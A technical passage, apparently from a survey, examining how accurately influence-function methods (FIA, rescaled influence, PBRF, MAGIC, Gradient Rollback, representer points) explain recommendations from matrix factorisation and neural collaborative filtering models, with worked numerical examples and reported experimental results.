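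The error should be largest for users with few ratings, because without a penalty the total leverage is always $K$ and fewer ratings share it. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the users with the fewest ratings had about nine left after the researchers held one out. With eight numbers per embedding, the average leverage for such a user would be 8/9, and FIA's estimate would be only about a ninth of a typical effect. For a user with 300 ratings, the average leverage would be 0.027 and the typical error under 3%.

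If a user has fewer ratings than the embedding has dimensions, a model without a penalty can usually fit all the user's ratings exactly. FIA would then assign every rating an influence of zero, because its estimate for each rating is proportional to the model's error on that rating. A penalty prevents a perfect fit, but if it is weak, the errors are still small and the leverages are close to 1, so the estimates remain far too small.

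Leverage also varies within one person's history. Suppose someone has rated forty comedies and one horror film. The comedies together determine the user's embedding in the directions that matter for comedy, while the horror film supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. If the system then recommends another horror film, the horror rating matters most, and FIA underestimates its influence more than that of any other rating. Cheng and colleagues do not report results by length of user history, so their test cannot show how often such cases occur.

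### Rescaled influence functions

This division is the correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins call rescaled influence functions. It equals a Newton step when each example adds only a simple term to the Hessian, as a single rating does in the user's half of FIA. It requires no new inverse for each rating, and the matrix has only $K$ rows and columns, so it should add little to FIA's running time.

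Uncorrected estimates still rank examples well when leverages are similar, but Rubinstein and Hopkins found an exception in a classifier of cat and dog photographs. When they removed groups of photographs chosen in different ways, the uncorrected estimates ranked the groups incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

For groups, the method adds up the corrected effects of the members, which can fail when the members resemble each other. Suppose a user rated three films 5, 5 and 2, all with an embedding of 1, so that without a penalty the fitted value is 4. Removing both fives lowers it to 2, a change of −2. The ordinary influence function gives −0.33 for each five, or −0.67 in total. The rescaled version gives −0.5 for each, which is correct for removing either one alone, but the total of −1 is only half the true change because each estimate assumes the other five is still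 in the data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum stays close to a full Newton step for the group if different examples contribute curvature in nearly unrelated directions. This condition is plausible for random high-dimensional vectors, but less so for a viewing history full of sequels. A Newton step for the whole group would give exactly −2 here, but it requires computing a new inverse Hessian for every group.

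Earlier theory for these corrections required strong convexity everywhere, meaning curvature above some positive minimum at all parameter values. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that strong convexity and a slowly changing Hessian need to hold only near the Newton step to guarantee a result close to a local minimum of the remaining loss. The full MF loss fails this local condition because it is flat along the rotations at every minimum. The ridge regressions in FIA satisfy it.

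Rubinstein and Hopkins also derived the size of the errors for logistic regression on random Gaussian features. When one random example is removed, the gap between the influence function and the Newton step is about $\sqrt d$ times the gap between the Newton step and retraining, where $d$ is the number of parameters and logarithmic factors are ignored. For $d = 64$, the first gap is about eight times the second. The analysis assumes far more than $d^2$ examples, and few individual viewing histories would be that long. All of their experiments used logistic regression too, so the case for adding the correction to FIA depends on the algebra of ridge regression.

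### Switches in a neural recommender

For NCF, FIA holds the network's weights fixed as well and varies only the two embeddings. The embeddings are the network's input, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out that the Hessian with respect to the input then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains only the network's first derivatives and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For squared error, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

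As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the user's half of the problem is again a linear regression, with the gradient of each predicted rating with respect to $p_u$ replacing the item embedding $q_j$. The leverage correction still applies.

The formula is inaccurate when a unit switches on or off. Suppose the score for a film is $3 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(p - 1)$ and the user's embedding is the single number $p = 1.1$, so the score is 3.2. Removing a rating moves $p$ to 0.9. The slope at 1.1 is 2, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.4, but the score stops falling at 3.0, so it falls by only 0.2. If $p$ moves from 0.9 to 1.1 instead, the starting slope is 0, so the formula predicts no change, but the score rises by 0.2.

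The same problem affects the training loss. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) note in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that software sets the second derivative of ReLU to zero even at the kink, where the derivative does not exist. They describe this derivative more accurately as an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows how to recover the missing curvature as extra terms on the boundaries where units switch. FIA relies on automatic differentiation, which leaves these terms out.

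Negative curvature arises instead from multiplying weights in different layers. A unit with incoming weight $a$, outgoing weight $b$ and input 1 produces $b\,\text{ReLU}(a)$, which is $ab$ while the unit is on. The squared error for a rating of 1 is then $(ab-1)^2$, the same function as in the smallest MF model. At $a = b = 0.5$, the curvature is −0.5 when both weights grow together, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix gives +1 for the same direction. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives the general result for a network with two layers of weights. If each unit stays on or off, the part of the Hessian that belongs to a single layer equals its Gauss-Newton counterpart. Only the part that links the two layers differs, and that difference vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly, which does not happen with film ratings because people rate too inconsistently.

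The loss cannot curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so negative curvature means that training stopped somewhere else. This is common, and according to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), the negative values found in practice are not necessarily small. FIA largely avoids the problem by leaving out the weights. Damping of $10^{-6}$ is enough for the embeddings of a ReLU network, where the curvature may be zero but not negative, but it would not offset a curvature of −0.5 in the full network.

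### GELU and the choice of damping

Another remedy is to remove the kink from the model. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, introduced ACCENT, a method that uses FIA to look for past actions without which a user would have received a different recommendation. They applied it to NCF, keeping FIA's code and changing only the batch size, and to Relational Collaborative Filtering (RCF), a neural recommender that also uses known relations between items. In RCF they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape:

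$$\text{GELU}(y) = y\,G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $y$. Its second derivative exists everywhere and, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), lies between about −0.11 and 0.80.

Koh and Liang smoothed their SVM only for the influence calculation, but Tran and colleagues trained RCF itself with GELU, so their explanations describe a slightly different model from the original RCF. The Hessian of the embeddings can also have negative curvature, because it now includes the second derivative of GELU multiplied by the model's error. If a prediction is $\text{GELU}(p)$ with $p = 0$ and the rating is 1, that rating contributes a curvature of $2(0.25 - 0.80) = -1.1$. With ReLU and $p$ just above zero, it would contribute +2. Other ratings may outweigh the negative contribution, but damping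 has to offset any negative curvature that remains. Tran and colleagues used a damping value of 0.01 for RCF.

A closer approximation to ReLU would not solve this. Dauphin and colleagues study a version, $yG(\beta y)$, that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative reaches about $0.8\beta$ at zero but is large only within roughly $1/\beta$ of zero. At $\beta = 100$, a rating would contribute a lot of curvature if it put a unit's input within about 0.01 of zero, and almost none otherwise, so the Hessian would depend heavily on a few ratings.

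Tran and colleagues made two more changes to RCF that suit influence functions. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, to make retraining less noisy. They also cut the number of training examples per interaction from fifty to one, so that removing an interaction meant removing a single example. Their estimates were closer to the results of retraining for RCF than for NCF, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show that GELU was the reason.

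The right amount of damping also depends on how many ratings the Hessian averages over. FIA averages its Hessian over the ratings of both the user and the item. Suppose a user has rated ten films whose embeddings are all 1, and the recommended film has 6,000 ratings. The user's total curvature is 20, which becomes 20/6,010, or 0.0033, in the average. Damping of $10^{-6}$ has no noticeable effect at that scale. Damping of 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their network, would cut the estimated influence of each of the user's ratings to a quarter. In a Hessian that averages over a million ratings, the same user's curvature is 0.00002, and even $10^{-6}$ lowers the estimates by about 5%.

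## What tests on neural networks have found since 2020

FIA's estimates for matrix factorisation can rely on the algebra of ridge regression, but no comparable algebra exists for a network in which training changes every weight. The evidence for those networks comes from experiments, and the newer ones include networks far larger than the 2,616-parameter model that Koh and Liang checked in 2017. These newer experiments used images, text and small tables of measurements, and none involved a recommender, so any conclusion drawn from them about neural collaborative filtering (NCF) is an inference.

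### Depth, width and weight decay

Basu and colleagues began with a network small enough to compute and invert the exact Hessian, so a crude solver could not be the cause of bad estimates. They trained it on Iris, a data set of flower measurements, and picked the test flower with the highest loss. They removed the one-sixth of training flowers with the largest influence, one at a time, and continued training for 7,500 steps after each removal. Then they compared the estimated and actual effects using the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the rankings of two lists agree and equals 1 when they match.

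With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.97 for a network with a single layer of five ReLU units. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51 and the Hessian was singular, so damping of 0.001 was needed. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. In networks with smooth tanh units, the correlation also fell with depth and improved with weight decay, so the kinks in ReLU were probably not the main problem.

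Basu and colleagues link the effect of depth to curvature, because the largest curvature of the loss rose as they added layers. The errors come from curvature that changes as the parameters move, which is probably more common in networks with sharply curved losses. High curvature alone should not cause errors, since the formula works as well for a steep parabola as for a shallow one.

They then trained the same kind of small convolutional network as Koh and Liang, again on a tenth of MNIST. They tested the 100 training images with the highest influence scores and, unlike the 2017 test, 100 images from around the 30th percentile. With weight decay, the correlations for the top images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. The correlations for the images around the 30th percentile were much lower. Good agreement for the highest-scoring images is therefore weak evidence of good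 agreement for the others.

The last comparison covered standard image networks on the full MNIST data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. These are the Spearman correlations for the 40 most influential training images. "Hard" is the test image with the highest loss, and "typical" is one with a median loss:

| Network | MNIST, hard | MNIST, typical | MNIST, hard, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, typical | CIFAR-10, hard, no weight decay |
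|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the estimates get worse as the networks get deeper. Weight decay always improves them there, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it, so it is not a dependable remedy. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55, and small differences within the table mean little. The gap between the small network and ResNet50 on MNIST is too large to be due to chance.

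On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the standard of comparison was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679, which can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used in such tests.

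### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues asked what the estimates measure, if not the result of retraining. They broke the difference between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained parameters.
2. The proximity gap is the effect of the penalty that damping adds.
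3. The non-convergence gap is the effect of extra training on an unfinished model.
4. The linearisation error comes from treating the model's response to a removal as a straight line.
5. The solver error comes from solving the equation with the Hessian only approximately.

The warm-start gap can arise even with a quadratic loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. One training example requires $a + b = 2$ and another requires $a = 2$, so training ends at (2, 0). If the second example is removed, any pair that adds up to 2 fits perfectly. Continued training stays at (2, 0), but gradient descent from (0, 0) goes to the nearest solution, (1, 1). The influence function predicts no change because the model already fits the second example perfectly, so it correctly predicts the result of continued training but not of retraining from (0, 0).

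Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that includes the first three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for a training example $z$, one starts from the trained parameters $\tilde\theta$ and replaces every training label with the model's own current prediction. This makes $\tilde\theta$ the best fit, even if the original training stopped early. One then rewards a higher loss on $z$, with a weight of $1/n$, and finds the new minimum:

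$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved. With squared error, it is the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. For other losses, it is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old one. The PBRF therefore describes a model that partly unlearns one example while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

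The PBRF differs from retraining, as the example of the four numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 shows. If training stopped early, at 4 instead of the mean of 5, then removing the 10 and training to the end gives 3.33. This change of −0.67 combines the effects of the removal and the extra training. The PBRF with $\lambda = 0$ is 2, a change of −2. The influence function gives a change of −1.5, which differs from −2 by the same leverage error as before, since $-1.5/0.75 = -2$.

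In their experiments, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from each of several models. For logistic regression all five parts were small. For neural networks, including an autoencoder with eight layers and a small language model, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement. On a tenth of MNIST, these were the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates for a test loss and three possible standards:

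| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 points, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.44 in absolute value, and seven of the ten retraining correlations fall short of that. The agreement with the PBRF is clear in every row, although LeNet's Spearman correlation was only 0.52, so the ranking was less reliable there. The retraining correlations are lower than many that Basu and colleagues reported, probably in part because random examples have smaller effects than the most influential ones.

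The two studies also differ on network size. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, and their linearisation error fell as networks got wider. Their width result is compatible with the other study's, because linearisation error is only one part of the total disagreement that study measured. Both found that weight decay generally helps. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimates moved closer to the PBRF and further from retraining.

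Whether agreement with the PBRF is enough depends on how influence functions are used. Bae and colleagues argue that most applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining results, and they show that the PBRF can find these examples. But an explanation such as "without this rating, the prediction would have been 4.3" is a claim about retraining, and agreement with the PBRF does not support it.

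### Differentiating the training run

A different approach still judges influence estimates against retraining but computes a better derivative. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss whenever the example comes up in training, and they fix the starting parameters and the order of the data. The same weights then always produce the same model, so retraining no longer adds noise, and the final prediction is a function of the weights. The influence of example $i$ is the derivative of that prediction with respect to $w_i$. MAGIC computes this derivative by differentiating through the actual training steps. The inverse-Hessian formula is a shortcut to the same derivative that works when training ends at a unique minimum.

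For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$. MAGIC starts from the gradient of the final prediction, $\Delta_T$, and goes through the steps in reverse. With all weights at 1 and $H_t$ as the Hessian of the batch's summed loss, the rule is

$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$$

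An example used at step $t$ receives $-\eta\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$, and its contributions from all steps add up to its influence.

Two training steps are enough to show how this works. A model predicts a single number $\theta$, which starts at 0, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ and a step size of 0.5. The first step uses the rating 4 and moves $\theta$ to 2. The second uses the rating 10 and moves it to 6. Going backwards, $\Delta_2 = 1$, so the 10 gets a value of $-0.5 \times (2-10) \times 1 = 4$. Then $\Delta_1 = (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$, so the 4 gets a value of $-0.5 \times (0-4) \times 0.5 = 1$. Repeating the run without the 10 ends at 2, which is 4 lower, and repeating it without the 4 ends at 5, which is 1 lower. Both values are therefore exact, even though training stopped before reaching the minimum at 7.

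The calculation here multiplies by the Hessian but never inverts it, so flat directions and negative curvature do not break the method, and the loss need not be convex. The training run as a whole must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. If doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect, the derivative is a useful guide to what removing the example would do. But a derivative computed along the original training path cannot show whether removal would lead training to a different valley of the loss surface.

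Ilyas and Engstrom report that many standard training routines are not smooth in this sense, though researchers can often find a variant that is. They also found that starting with a few hundred steps of ordinary training is enough to make the rest smooth, but the method then leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the training examples and repeated the training run, using many different subsets. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual test losses averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The correlation fell as they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%. Since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 photographs, the test does not directly measure how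 accurate the estimate is for a single photograph.

The main drawback is that every prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use fewer passes than there are predictions by running each pass on a weighted combination of predictions and estimating the individual influences from the results.

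### Dependence on the training recipe

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how far this accuracy extends. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic problems. They used MAGIC to score blocks of training text by their effect on the loss for held-out arithmetic problems, then removed random blocks and retrained.

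The calculation overflowed over a full run of the smaller model. The running quantity $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over 30,518 steps, while a standard 32-bit number can hold only about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the size of $\Delta_t$ fixed the overflow, but the resulting scores had correlations of 0.22 and 0.17 with retraining, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Capping also changes the derivative, so these results do not show how well the exact derivative would have performed.

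Short stretches of training give clearer evidence. In the larger model, Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint, and found median correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, correlations were 0.57 to 0.94 over windows of 100 steps, but only 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Correlations were also higher with larger batches, at 0.97 to 0.99 for 512 blocks per step compared with 0.08 for 64. The runs with larger batches also had fewer steps, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

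A small constant in the optimiser made a similar difference. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Adding a constant under the root removes this problem. With the constant at zero, the scores were not finite; at $10^{-6}$, the correlation was 0.96; at $10^{-4}$, the model no longer learned arithmetic. The smoothness that replaces convexity therefore depends on the whole training procedure, and the range of settings that provide it can be narrow.

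The scores also applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings of the same blocks never exceeded 0.09. But across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, while web text was usually rare in both groups.

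### Exact answers to different questions

Even perfect calculations can rank training examples differently if they define influence differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three choices behind any influence score: the output it refers to, the change made to the training example, and the way the model then adjusts.

They tested these choices on pictures of clothing, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss was smooth and strongly convex, and they trained to a gradient below $10^{-12}$, so neither multiple minima nor unfinished training could affect the result. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

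| Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an example or adding a tiny weight ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 | 99% |
| Removing an example or adding a large weight ($10^{-1}$) | 0.771 | 89% |
| Effect on the loss or on the raw class score | 0.408 | 70% |
| One training step or full adjustment by the inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

The first row supports the basic idea of influence functions, since making a very small change to each example's weight ranks the examples almost the same way as removing them does. The last row is the most striking, because the inverse-Hessian and one-step rankings, which reflect two common ways of letting the model adjust, agree barely more often than chance. The inverse Hessian included damping of 0.01, which should have made the two rankings more alike, since very strong damping turns the inverse-Hessian ranking into the one-step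 ranking.

A low correlation between two methods therefore need not mean that either is inaccurate. Li and colleagues recommend comparing an estimate only with a standard based on the same three choices. In the study by Bae and colleagues, for example, retraining and the PBRF let the model adjust in different ways.

The best choice of output also depends on the task. Li and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the training images in CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to find them. Average precision was 0.42 when they measured influence on the raw class score, 0.54 on the loss, and 0.59 on the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. Another method did best with the raw class score.

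### Inferences for NCF

FIA estimates influence in NCF by varying only two embeddings and holding the network's weights fixed, so the low correlations found for deep image networks do not directly apply to it. But retraining an NCF model does change those weights and can end at a different solution. Cheng and colleagues' retraining test covered only the rating with the largest estimate in each case, and the image results are a reason to test ratings with smaller estimates too.

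Model size is also not enough to determine whether influence estimates are accurate for recommenders. A MovieLens model with 64 numbers per embedding has about 0.6 embedding parameters per rating, close to the 0.5 parameters per image in Koh and Liang's small network. A Yelp model with 256 numbers per embedding has 18 per rating, and ResNet50 has roughly 400 per MNIST image. If accuracy falls as this ratio rises, estimates for the larger Yelp models are more likely to be wrong, but nobody has measured the relationship in a recommender.

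MAGIC could in principle apply to NCF, since NCF also learns through gradient steps. But explaining ten recommendations for each of the 25,815 Yelp users would take 258,150 backward passes through training, unless some could be combined. The training recipe would also need its own smoothness check.

NCF's final function $\sigma$ always rises with its input, and Li and colleagues prove that such a function leaves the exact ranking unchanged. Explaining the predicted probability therefore gives the same order as explaining the raw score behind it. Influence on the gap between two recommended items, however, can produce a different order.

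If NCF behaved like the language models Lee and colleagues studied, services that regularly retrain their recommender could see a new random seed change the ratings named in an explanation even when the recommendation stayed the same. A direct test would be to train several NCF models on identical data with different seeds and compare the five most influential ratings for each recommendation.

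## Explaining recommendations without second derivatives

FIA and MAGIC both need second derivatives, but two other methods for factor models need only first derivatives. Gradient Rollback records how each rating changes the embeddings during training and undoes those changes afterwards. Representer points split the final prediction into one term per rating.

### Recording and undoing updates

Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, keep a running total $\gamma_z$ for every training example $z$. It starts at zero, and whenever training uses $z$, the method adds the resulting change in the parameters:

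$$\gamma_z \leftarrow \gamma_z - \alpha_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size. After training, $\hat\theta - \gamma_z$ estimates the parameters that training without $z$ would have produced, and the estimated influence of $z$ on a score $f$ is $f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta - \gamma_z)$.

Gradient Rollback ignores how removing one rating changes later updates, as the two-step example for MAGIC shows. The rating 4 moved the model's single number from 0 to 2, and the rating 10 then moved it to 6, so the recorded changes are 2 and 4. Undoing the 10 gives 2, which is correct. Undoing the 4 gives 4, but training without it ends at 5, because the 10 moves the number further when it starts from 0 instead of 2. MAGIC uses the Hessian to account for these changes in later updates.

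The error can grow with the length of training. Suppose the same kind of model learns from the ratings 3, 4 and 5 with a step size of 0.01. Once its number has settled near 4, each further pass adds about 0.01 to the record of the 5 and subtracts about 0.01 from the record of the 3. After 100 more passes, the record of the 5 has grown by about 1, although the true influence of that rating is still 0.5.

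### Storage and batch size

The method suits matrix factorisation (MF) because a training step on one rating changes only two embeddings, each of length $K$, so the record for a rating needs $2K$ numbers. The original application was knowledge graphs, whose facts are triples such as "China, has treaties with, Egypt". A triple has three embeddings of length $h$, so the records for a data set $D$ take $3h|D|$ numbers.

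Lawrence and colleagues describe the records as about the size of the model, but for one of their own datasets the records are about 55 times as large. That dataset, FB15K-237, is a collection of general facts with about 270,000 training triples and 14,500 entities, and the estimate assumes 100 numbers per embedding. For MovieLens 1M with 64 numbers per embedding, the records would take 128 million numbers, about 200 times the model's 624,000 parameters. That is half a gigabyte at standard precision, which is manageable. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) is much harder because every training step also changes the shared weights. With 164,000 of these weights, a full record for a million ratings would need 164 billion more numbers.

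Exact records also require training on one example at a time, which is slow. Lawrence and colleagues did this in their experiments, using the Adam optimiser. Adam's steps include momentum from earlier examples, so even then a recorded change is not due to one rating alone.

### What the guarantee covers

Gradient Rollback comes with an error bound that does not require convexity. It assumes that the score lies between 0 and 1, that a change in the parameters changes the score by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times that distance. If step $t$ has size at most $c/t$, and $a$ is short for the product $\beta c$, then after $T$ steps on $n$ examples the expected error is strictly below

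$$\Lambda = \frac{a+1}{a\,(n-1)}\left(c\,L^2\,T^{a}\right)^{1/(a+1)}$$

The proof compares two training runs, one with the example and one without. Subtracting $\gamma_z$ removes the part of the gap between the runs that the example's own updates created. The rest of the gap arises because the other examples' updates are computed at different parameter values in the two runs.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Lawrence and colleagues show that $\Lambda$ also bounds the true effect of removing an example, so a method that estimated zero influence for every rating would also have an error of at most $\Lambda$. The theorem improves on that only by making the inequality strict, and it compares upper bounds, not actual errors. It also doesn't directly cover the experiments, because it assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used Adam.

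The analysis correctly implies that the method should work better on stable models. When Lawrence and colleagues limited the length of the embeddings on Nations, a small data set about relations between countries, the estimates correlated better with the results of retraining.

### Tests by removal

Lawrence and colleagues removed the examples with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model from scratch. They explained 100 predictions on the 100,000-rating version of MovieLens, treating each rating as a triple of user, rating value and film. With DistMult, a model that multiplies three embeddings entry by entry and sums the results, removing the top-ranked example lowered the predicted probability in 68% of cases, compared with 53% for a random example that shared an element with the prediction. With ten examples removed, the figures were 82% and 52%. Removing every example with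 a positive estimated influence always lowered the probability, but that meant deleting about 16,700 ratings per prediction.

These results show that the ranking is informative, at least after short training. To save time, Lawrence and colleagues made only one pass through the MovieLens data, so the test could not reveal errors that build up over many passes.

The Gradient Rollback paper used CRIAGE for its comparison with influence functions. CRIAGE, a 2019 method, applies a similar first-order approximation to knowledge graphs but considers only triples with the same object as the prediction. On the Nations dataset, removing one triple chosen by Gradient Rollback changed the model's top prediction in 27% of cases, compared with 16% for CRIAGE. When Gradient Rollback was restricted to the same triples as CRIAGE, the figure was 25%, so the wider choice of triples explains little of the gap.

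Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues later found the opposite in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021). They chose 100 facts that a model ranked first, deleted one neighbouring triple for each and retrained the model. They then averaged one divided by each fact's new rank, a measure that starts at 1.00 and falls as the deletions do more damage. For DistMult on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, the average fell to 0.28 with deletions chosen by influence functions, 0.87 with random neighbours and 0.95 with Gradient Rollback. On FB15K-237, where each fact has more neighbours to support it, the figures were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68.

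Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that Gradient Rollback failed because it needs a batch size of 1 and because its estimate ignores the fact being explained. The second reason does not match the published algorithm, which recalculates the score of that fact with the rolled-back embeddings. The lack of second derivatives probably did not cause the failure either, because a plain inner product of the two loss gradients at the end of training also reached 0.28 on WN18RR. The inner product took 7 seconds for all 100 facts, compared with 30 seconds for Gradient Rollback and 79 minutes for influence functions on the whole model.

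### A prediction as a sum over ratings

Representer points need no record of training. Tsai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, start from a version of MF that learns the whole table of predictions $\Theta$ directly:

$$\min_\Theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - \Theta_{ui})^2 + \lambda\|\Theta\|_*$$

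The nuclear norm $\|\Theta\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values, the numbers on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ in the decomposition $\hat\Theta = U\Sigma V^\top$. Penalising the norm pushes many singular values to exactly zero, so short embeddings can describe the table.

Let $E$ be the table of errors $r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui}$, with zeros where there is no rating. At the minimum, the pull of the data balances the pull of the penalty:

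$$\frac{2}{n}E = \lambda\,(UV^\top + W), \qquad WV = 0$$

The matrix $W$ appears because the nuclear norm has kinks where singular values are zero. Multiplying both sides on the right by $V\Sigma V^\top$ removes $W$ and turns $UV^\top$ into $\hat\Theta$. With $\tilde q_i$ as row $i$ of $V\sqrt\Sigma$, each prediction becomes a sum over the user's past ratings:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_j \underbrace{\frac{2\,(r_{uj} - \hat r_{uj})}{\lambda n}}_{\text{importance}}\ \underbrace{\tilde q_j^\top \tilde q_i}_{\text{similarity}}$$

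An old rating's importance depends only on how badly the model fits it. A matching formula divides the same score among other people's ratings of item $i$, using similarities between users. Each formula sums to the full prediction, so adding the two would count it twice.

The squared error and the nuclear norm are both convex in $\Theta$, so a table that satisfies the balance condition is a global minimum. The algebra does not require strict convexity or an invertible Hessian, and it holds even where the penalty is not differentiable.

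The usual MF loss is not convex in its embeddings, but the split does not depend on that. With a penalty of $\lambda\|p_u\|^2$, the gradient for one user is zero when $\lambda p_u = \sum_j (r_{uj} - \hat r_{uj})\,q_j$, and therefore

$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j (r_{uj} - \hat r_{uj})\, q_j^\top q_i$$

This holds wherever training has stopped at zero gradient, even at a saddle. Tsai and colleagues also apply their method to MF without a penalty, assuming that the model is "implicitly regularized". The terms then no longer add up to the prediction. At an exact minimum they add up to zero, so they can only serve as a ranking.

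They first rescale the embeddings with a singular value decomposition, so that the similarities depend only on the table of predictions. This avoids the arbitrary cosine similarities that Steck and colleagues found. The decomposition can work on the two embedding matrices separately, without building the full table.

### A share of the score is not an influence

The two-film example with a penalty of 1 shows how a term in this sum differs from the effect of removing a rating. The model predicts 2.75 for film T:

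| | Film F | Film G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact (sensitivity times rating) | 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Representer term | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| FIA's estimate of influence | 0.29 | 0.17 | – |
| Actual influence, with film embeddings fixed | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

The first row uses the measure that Rastegarpanah and colleagues proposed in 2017. This measure and the representer terms both split the prediction exactly, but they rank the films differently. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that a split identifies the ratings whose removal would change the score most.

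FIA and representers both multiply a rating's error by a measure of similarity between two films. FIA's measure uses the inverse of the curvature from both the user's ratings and the penalty, while the representer formula uses only the penalty's curvature, $\lambda$. When each embedding is a single number, the two methods' estimates differ by the same factor for every rating, which is six here. With longer embeddings, the methods can also rank the ratings differently.

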